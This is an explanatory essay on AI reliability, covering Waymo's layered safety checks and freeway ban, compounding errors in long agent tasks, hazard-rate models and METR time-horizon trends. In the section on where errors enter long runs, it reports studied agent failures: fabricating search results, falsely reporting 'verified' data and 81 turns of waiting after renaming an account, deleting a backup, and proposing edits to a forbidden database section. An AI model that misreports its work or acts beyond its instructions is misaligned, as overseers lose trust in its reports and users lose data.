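Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in Waymo's cars, explained the company's methods in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Each car uses cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar to measure shapes by laser, and radar to track speed, even in fog and heavy rain. The car also has a detailed map of what the road normally looks like, so its onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

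Early self-driving software used a separate program for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or changes in traffic lights. Waymo found these programs impossible to maintain as its service grew, so it replaced them with a few larger models that learn from much more data. Its engineers also rely heavily on a simulator and on an automated critic that looks for bad driving.

Waymo checks these models with a separate system on board the car. The driving software proposes a path, and the second system tests it against physical limits and traffic law, blocking it if it would break a limit or risk a collision. Thirumalai calls this design "non-negotiable" for expanding a driverless service safely.

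A checker of this kind can add reliability without improving the driving software. If it catches nine out of ten dangerous plans, dangerous actions become ten times rarer, which adds one nine of reliability. But the gain is smaller when both systems make the same mistake. A checker that also fails to recognize a closed lane will approve a plan to drive down it. Waymo's checker uses AI too, and the company does not say how many dangerous plans it catches.

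Waymo also doesn't say how much each of these methods contributed. It has a commercial reason to stress that all of them are necessary, since Tesla is trying to do without lidar. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. If he is right, newer companies cannot catch up with Waymo just by training a smarter model. That conclusion suits Waymo, but the failures of earlier competitors are consistent with it.

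### The freeway setback of 2026

Waymo's cars have had more trouble on freeways than its record on city streets would suggest. Brooks notes that the company withdrew from freeways on May 19, 2026, after several safety incidents. It later returned, but on November 11 the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety".

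Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas and paused them in all five, including in states where the order had no force. It said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. Waymo is still testing on freeways, but with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Its freeway driving has thus returned to the arrangement Google used in 2009.

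The ban is consistent with Waymo's injury figures, which exclude freeways, but it shows that a good average is not enough for a regulator. The DMV acted on a pattern of dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt. That was reasonable because road workers have little protection from a car that drives into their closure at freeway speed. Construction zones are also hard for Waymo's design, because the road no longer matches the map and the usual lane rules do not apply. The onboard checker evidently did not stop every mistake in these zones.

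### How far from solved?

In late 2025, skeptics could make a good case that self-driving was far from solved. Most of the companies that attempted it had given up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, Apple and Cruise closed their projects in 2024, and Waymo abandoned driverless trucks in 2023. Waymo had announced deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles from Jaguar and Chrysler, but it had only about 2,000 in service in August 2025. Skeptics reasoned that Waymo would have deployed far more if the technology worked. They also pointed to its dependence on remote staff and detailed maps, and suspected that its engineers were adjusting the software street by street, which would be impractical for a whole country.

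Waymo's expansion in 2026 weakens the last of these arguments, because it could hardly have gone from five major cities to 13 operating areas in about a year if every street had needed special attention. The small fleet is also weak evidence that the cars were unreliable, since it would have been small anyway if each car lost money, as Karpathy believed. But the skeptics were right that unusual situations remained a problem. Waymo's service works on mapped city streets, in places without much snow, with staff available to help. No company yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can.

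A $500 bet made in 2010 between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the writer Ryan Avent depended on this distinction. Avent would win if, on his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person with no driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or "over the air".

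*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee won the bet when it came due in March. By then Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, but none from Washington to Philadelphia. Even if it had offered that trip, Lee could have argued that Waymo's use of remote assistants broke the terms. Avent would have won years earlier if the bet had been about whether a stranger could hail a driverless taxi in at least one American city.

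Lee was less accurate about the cause of the delay. In 2010 he expected lawsuits and cautious regulators to hold the cars back even if the technology was ready. According to the notes for a March 2026 episode of Lee and Ball's *AI Summer*, he was right for the wrong reasons, because logistics and a long series of edge cases had slowed Waymo more than regulation had. He was more accurate about the technology. In a comment under the original bet, he guessed that software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s, and it has done so on injury crashes.

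His guess shows that not everyone in the field was wildly optimistic. *Self driving car bets*, an essay by someone who bet on driverless taxis and lost, also recalls that most experts thought the technology was unlikely to be ready by 2023. The gap between forecast and reality looks largest when measured against the forecasts of the most confident companies.

### Stall, slow progress or lag

Self-driving cars needed a person at the wheel in 2015. A decade later they drove with nobody at the wheel and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so progress did not stall overall. Slow progress best explains why Waymo still put safety drivers in most of the cars that carried passengers before 2020. Karpathy recalls gaining two or three nines of reliability in five years at Tesla, which suggests a similar pace outside Waymo.

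There was also a lag after 2020. Waymo had a working driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs, but to expand, it had to map other cities, build up a fleet, hire remote staff and obtain permits. The 3/*p* rule made part of this lag unavoidable. Even if the cars were already safer than human drivers in 2020, nobody could have known until they had driven millions of miles without a safety driver, and Waymo could collect those miles only by running a service.

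The explanation can also differ between roads in the same area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets of San Francisco, and the main limits on its growth there are now practical, such as the number of cars. On the freeways outside the city, its cars still make errors that Waymo has to fix before it can carry passengers there again.

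## Calculate how errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must go right, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. The overnight database migration has 200 steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete only 13% of such migrations (0.99²⁰⁰), and one that gets 99.9% right would complete 82%.

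This multiplication applies only where every step has to be right. If the 200 steps were 200 separate customer complaints, an agent with 99% accuracy would mishandle two of them on average, and few managers would care that it seldom handled all 200 correctly. In the migration, one wrong decision about which accounts are closed can spoil everything that follows.

### The claim that long runs are doomed

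Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University and Meta, used the formula in March 2023 to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each one back in as input for the next. In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) repeats the argument and defines *e* as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Even if only one token in 10,000 did this, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

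A similar remark about agents circulated in March 2025. Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that a 1% error rate compounds over 5,000 steps until a correct answer is a matter of chance. She took the quotation from Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, apparently reporting the same remark, gives the number of steps as 50 to 100 and the result as "potentially 50/50".

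ITPro's version is almost certainly correct. At 99% per step, the chance of success is 61% after 50 steps and 37% after 100. After 5,000 steps, it would be less than one in a billion billion.

Hassabis's point is also narrower in ITPro's version, where he is talking about planning with a world model, which an AI system uses to predict the results of its actions, rather than about agents at work in general. Such a plan drifts because the system predicts each result without getting new information along the way. The migration agent, by contrast, gets the real result of each command before it chooses the next one.

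### Are errors independent, and is every error fatal?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and questions whether it describes the systems people actually run. The formula requires errors to be independent, so that earlier mistakes do not affect the chance of later ones, and it requires every error to be fatal. LeCun himself described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

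Whether the agent can recover from its errors matters more. Suppose the migration agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Then 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 82% of migrations instead of 13%. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making one-tenth as many. To complete 99% of migrations, the agent could leave a lasting error on only one step in 20,000. If it still made mistakes on 1% of steps, it would have to repair 99.5% of them.

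Language models repair some of their errors. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer. This means errors don't have to accumulate, but models may still not repair enough of them to complete a long task.

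Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence. A software agent often has such evidence, such as an error message when a conversion program crashes. But if the program runs without crashing on the wrong accounts, nothing prompts the agent to correct the mistake.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since some databases are harder than others. Suppose the agent makes a fatal error on 0.1% of steps with familiar kinds of database and 1.9% with unfamiliar ones, and that it meets equal numbers of each. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 82% of the familiar migrations and 2% of the unfamiliar ones. That is 42% overall, three times the simple formula's result for a 1% error rate. For the same average error rate, uneven errors thus raise the overall completion rate but make it a poor predictor of success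 on any particular database.

### From the accuracy of a step to the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made LeCun's two assumptions deliberately and drew a more hopeful conclusion. They asked how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success falls to some level *s*. They call this length the horizon, *H*. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

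*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step would look like stagnation on a single-step test, but it extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason to keep investing in better models. A supporter of LeCun, quoted in the forum post, found the same fact disappointing, because halving the error rate is a great feat that "merely doubles" the length. The last column supports the pessimistic view, since an operator who needs 99% success can hand over only a seventieth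 as many steps as one who accepts 50%.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired each of a set of common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

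Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its attempts. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it got no more than about 95.5% of turns right. The same models were almost perfect when tested separately on looking up numbers and on adding pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

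Accuracy also fell as the task went on. Possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's exposure to its own mistakes. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a correct history, very large models were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the same way it began, so it makes more mistakes when the text already contains many.

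Self-conditioning matters when an agent can repair its errors, because the agent that has just made a mistake also has to notice and correct it. The 90% repair rate in the earlier example could be much lower after two or three errors in a row. Self-conditioning doesn't change *p*ⁿ, which treats the first error as fatal, so later errors make no difference.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to think before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to recheck their earlier totals, some made new arithmetic errors while checking, and others reached the limit on how much text they could read. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because a running total makes the older turns unnecessary,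 whereas a migration agent needs its early instructions throughout.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed no more than six. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions. These results are from 2025, and the task was far simpler than office work.

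It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs from three existing tests and judged that something similar happened in 20% of the failures on one, 33% on another and 48% on the third. They caution that deciding whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Steps are an awkward unit for real work, because one agent may take 50 steps to do a job that takes another 200. The research organisation METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each agent's results on tasks of different lengths. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%.

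Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given that none has occurred so far. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability

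*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon rather than the predicted third, but the difference is within the margin of error.

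Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Human experts did not follow the rule. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they should have completed about 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

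In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can change as the task proceeds:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's rule. With *k* below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he noted, a more flexible curve always fits better.

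The table compares the three values of *k* for a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 4-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

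A falling hazard helps anyone who wants an agent to attempt a very long project and can tolerate failure, but it hurts an operator who needs high reliability. If the migration would take an expert four hours, the agent fails 7% of the time under constant hazard and 16% under the Weibull curve. An operator who needs 99% success can hand over 35 minutes of work under constant hazard, but only two minutes under the Weibull curve.

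The values at the extremes of the table may be unreliable, however. Competent programmers can plainly work for longer than a second and a half, the curve's estimate, before their chance of failure reaches 1%. Since the curve is so far off for humans at 99% success, it may also be wrong for agents at that level.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

The two-minute figure depends heavily on the value of *k*. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. With *k* = 0.9, the 99% horizon would be 22 minutes.

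The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which is shaped much like the Weibull in the middle but differs at the ends. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

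More of the same data would not easily settle the matter. By the 3/*p* rule, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time at one length of task. METR has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. It usually runs each task eight times, but repeated attempts at one task share the same difficulties, so they provide less evidence than attempts at eight different tasks. A faulty scoring program on a single task could also create the appearance of a 1% failure rate.

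A few unexpected failures can change METR's estimates considerably. The curve it fits to an agent's results puts the chance of failing a very easy task near zero, but agents occasionally fail one. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Both changed because those few failures had stretched the curve over a wider range of task lengths.

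The idea that the hazard falls during a task has a deeper problem. METR records whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so Hamilton inferred the change in hazard by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that this method can't separate a hazard that falls within each task from differences between tasks. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

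The agent's hazard is a constant 0.1% per step on familiar databases and a constant 1.9% on unfamiliar ones. The average hazard starts at 1%. By step 200, nearly all the migrations of unfamiliar databases have failed, so 97% of the surviving runs involve familiar databases and the average has dropped to 0.15%. An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works, although its hazard has not changed in any run.

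The difference matters to an operator who is considering watching only the first hour. If the hazard really falls within each run, an uneventful first hour is reassuring on any database. If it doesn't, an uneventful hour only suggests that the database is an easy one, and an operator who already knows it is hard learns nothing. It would help to run the same migration many times on copies of the database and record where each run first goes wrong.

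### Converting growing horizons into nines

Karpathy described progress in driving as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. METR describes progress in agents as a time horizon that keeps doubling. Both can describe the same improvement, even though METR's description makes it sound much faster.

Under constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* has a failure rate of about 0.69 × *t*/*T* on a task of length *t*, if *t* is fairly short compared with *T*. Doubling *T* therefore halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, takes about 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 is about ten. If the horizon grows exponentially, each additional nine takes the same amount of time.

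METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, which equals one more nine of reliability every 23 months. Ord's similar calculation gave two years. On that trend, agents were gaining reliability about as fast as Tesla's cars had by Karpathy's recollection (one nine every 20 to 30 months). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates tenfold growth a year from METR's early-2026 figures. At that rate, horizons double every 3.6 months and agents gain one nine a year, about twice Tesla's pace.

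If the hazard falls during a task, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes longer to achieve than it would with a constant hazard. With *k* = 0.6, the horizon has to grow about 46-fold to cut the failure rate on a fixed task tenfold. That takes 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven. Ord notes that *k* has changed little as models have improved, so there is no sign yet that the required growth is shrinking.

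These differences greatly affect a forecast. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the migration would take an expert four hours, and the company wants 99.9% success. The table shows how long the company would have to wait.

| | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |

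All four figures assume that the trend continues. They also measure time, whereas Karpathy was talking about work. If every nine takes the same work, nines arrive at a steady rate only if developers put in the same effort each year. If their effort grows, nines should arrive faster and horizons should grow faster than exponentially. If their effort doubles every year and they still gain only one nine a year, each nine is taking twice as much work as the last.

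A steady trend in horizons is therefore weak evidence for Karpathy's rule unless a forecaster also knows how much effort produced it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of developers' spending on computing. If that is right, growth has been fast recently partly because developers shifted resources toward a productive method, which they cannot do indefinitely. But they may find other ways to increase their effort, such as giving more of the work to agents.

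### Where errors enter long runs

To find out when runs go wrong, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the runs for which they could compare positions, the median mistake came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. On the 200-step migration, this would mean a mistake at about step 36 and a visible failure at about step 170.

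In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision even though it had the information to make the right one. In 26%, it made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done.

Wang and colleagues open with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

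In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

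These findings suggest that agents repair fewer than 90% of their errors, but they can't establish the true repair rate, because the study included only failed runs and so left out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. The only human check on the model's readings was a comparison of its choice of the first mistake with existing human labels. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases.

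The mistakes came early in the runs, which fits Hamilton's falling hazard. If fatal errors were rare and equally likely at any point, half would come after the midpoint of the run. But a run tends to get longer after a mistake, because the agent repeats itself or waits for an answer that never comes. Without the 81 turns of waiting, the renaming of the account would have come later as a share of the run.

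As with the running totals, long runs can break down even when each decision is easy. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson in which models manage a simulated vending business through a long series of simple decisions. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their test, HORIZON, lengthens a task by adding subtasks. Success typically held up or declined gradually at first, then collapsed. It collapsed after very few additions on web tasks but held up for longer on database tasks. This pattern fits neither Ord's rule nor Hamilton's. If the chance of failing each subtask were constant, an agent would lose the same proportion of its remaining successes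 with each added subtask.

A collapse suggests that the hazard rises with length, whereas Hamilton found that it falls. The results need not conflict, because adding subtasks also gives the agent more to plan and more past work to remember. METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many other ways, and some of the long ones may be easy for their length. HORIZON used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so newer agents will probably collapse only on longer tasks, if at all.

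As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory made up a larger share of the total. Some of the examples would ruin the company's migration. One agent deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. Another was told never to touch the payments section of a database but later proposed deleting an index there, even though it could still read the instruction. In a third case, an early table wrongly included deleted records, so every later result built on it was too high. None of these errors looks like a random slip that is equally likely at every step.

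### The comparison with a car's risk per mile

A car accumulates risk over distance much as an agent accumulates it over a task. Waymo's hazard rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that rate were constant, a Waymo car would have a 50% chance of driving about a million miles without an injury crash, while the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have the same chance of driving 184,000 miles without one. A ten-mile Waymo ride would carry a risk of about one in 150,000.

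An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail about one four-hour migration in 15, even if its risk of failure stayed constant throughout the task. That failure rate is 10,000 times Waymo's injury rate. But an ordinary failed migration is more like a ride that leaves the passenger stranded than one that injures someone, and Waymo's injury figures don't count stranded passengers.

The risk per mile isn't constant either, as Waymo found at freeway construction zones. But if the roads are similar, doubling the length of a ride should roughly double the risk. A software task twice as long may be more than twice as risky, because its later steps depend more heavily on earlier ones.

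An operator can make a long task more like a series of short rides by dividing it into stages and checking the result of each. With 99% accuracy per step and no repair, the agent would need seven or eight attempts on average to get through all 200 steps, or about 1,500 steps of work. Splitting the migration into four stages of 50 steps and repeating any stage that fails reduces the average to about 330 steps. The saving depends on catching the errors at the end of each stage and being able to undo the stage and start it again.

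## Measure whether agent reliability is still improving

An agent can fail often today and still be improving quickly, so a high failure rate at a single date doesn't show that progress has stalled. Forecasters mainly need to know the trend in reliability, while an operator deciding whether to let an agent run a migration tonight mainly needs to know how reliable it is now.

METR tests agents on a fixed set of tasks, and OpenAI tracks the work that its own researchers delegate to them. Both found improvement during 2026, but their estimates of the current level differ more than tenfold.

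### How METR turns human time into a score

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it contracts and who have about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Agents then attempt the same tasks. Software scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

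The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The people METR times start with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new freelancer. An engineer who has run a company's database for years might need one day for a migration that takes a newcomer a week. Measured in that engineer's hours, the agent's horizon would be much shorter.

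An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that repeats one kind of migration could therefore see far more or far fewer failures than you would expect from the horizon.

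METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but none for 99%. A 99% figure would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to time people accurately. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but METR has the least data at the level of success operators care about most.

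### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had enlarged its task set in January, but only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

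A November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used more open-ended and much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, so GPT-6 Astra presumably still fails about half of such tasks.

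A rough check supports the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to forty in a year takes three doublings, or one every four months. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between, but if progress had stalled, the two horizons would be much closer.

An operator who needs 80% success is limited to much shorter tasks. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, it put the 80% horizon at just over one hour. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's ratio is between those of the two Claude models, its 80% horizon is about four to ten hours.

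Agents did much worse at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

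The likely explanation is Karpathy's point that models improve most at work that software can score automatically. Scoring is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. The three measures on which Epoch AI, a research organisation, saw progress speed up were similarly concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that harder-to-check work might not have sped up as much.

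These results show that models perform poorly on the judgment tasks, but they can't show that progress has stalled, because METR has no earlier scores on the same tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the four-part definition of reliability, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### How sound is METR's trend?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. In October, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. He also used a flexible curve to relate a task's difficulty to the time a human needs for it.

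For AI systems, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, though difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon grew from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both grew tenfold.

So some of the past growth in METR's time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. But the flat stretch can't explain the doublings of 2026, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in early 2025, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the leading models have moved further from it since then.

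The times METR assigns to its tasks are uncertain too, since some people fail and others never attempt a task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from late November, carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

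The trend is more reliable than the level. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion, but the doubling time would not change. Only a percentage error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one that he could not test, that METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks. Their times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and growth would have been faster than METR reported.

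*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Like METR's tests, it shows rapid growth up to early 2026, with the length of task that models can manage doubling every 4.8 months. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate for the same model.

Even a well-measured trend depends on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims that progress is exponential, or that it has stalled, need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A company can avoid much of this problem by measuring something narrower than general capability, such as how often each new version of an agent fails on the same set of database migrations.

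### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Tests are cleaner than ordinary work, so OpenAI's figures on tasks from researchers are a useful comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, was the first of two reports that year with the same main title. It found that agents' success rates on these tasks generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

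In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the figures to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main result, that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The table compares the tasks agents completed without human intervention in March and October.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
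|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a trained model. This difference only partly fits METR's results. Monitoring gives an agent frequent feedback, but code can also be tested automatically, so feedback alone cannot explain the poor result for inference code. Udinmwen describes the failed coding tasks as complex, and complexity may matter as much as feedback.

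OpenAI explained in September that another AI agent, rather than researchers, read the records and judged whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was classified as uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

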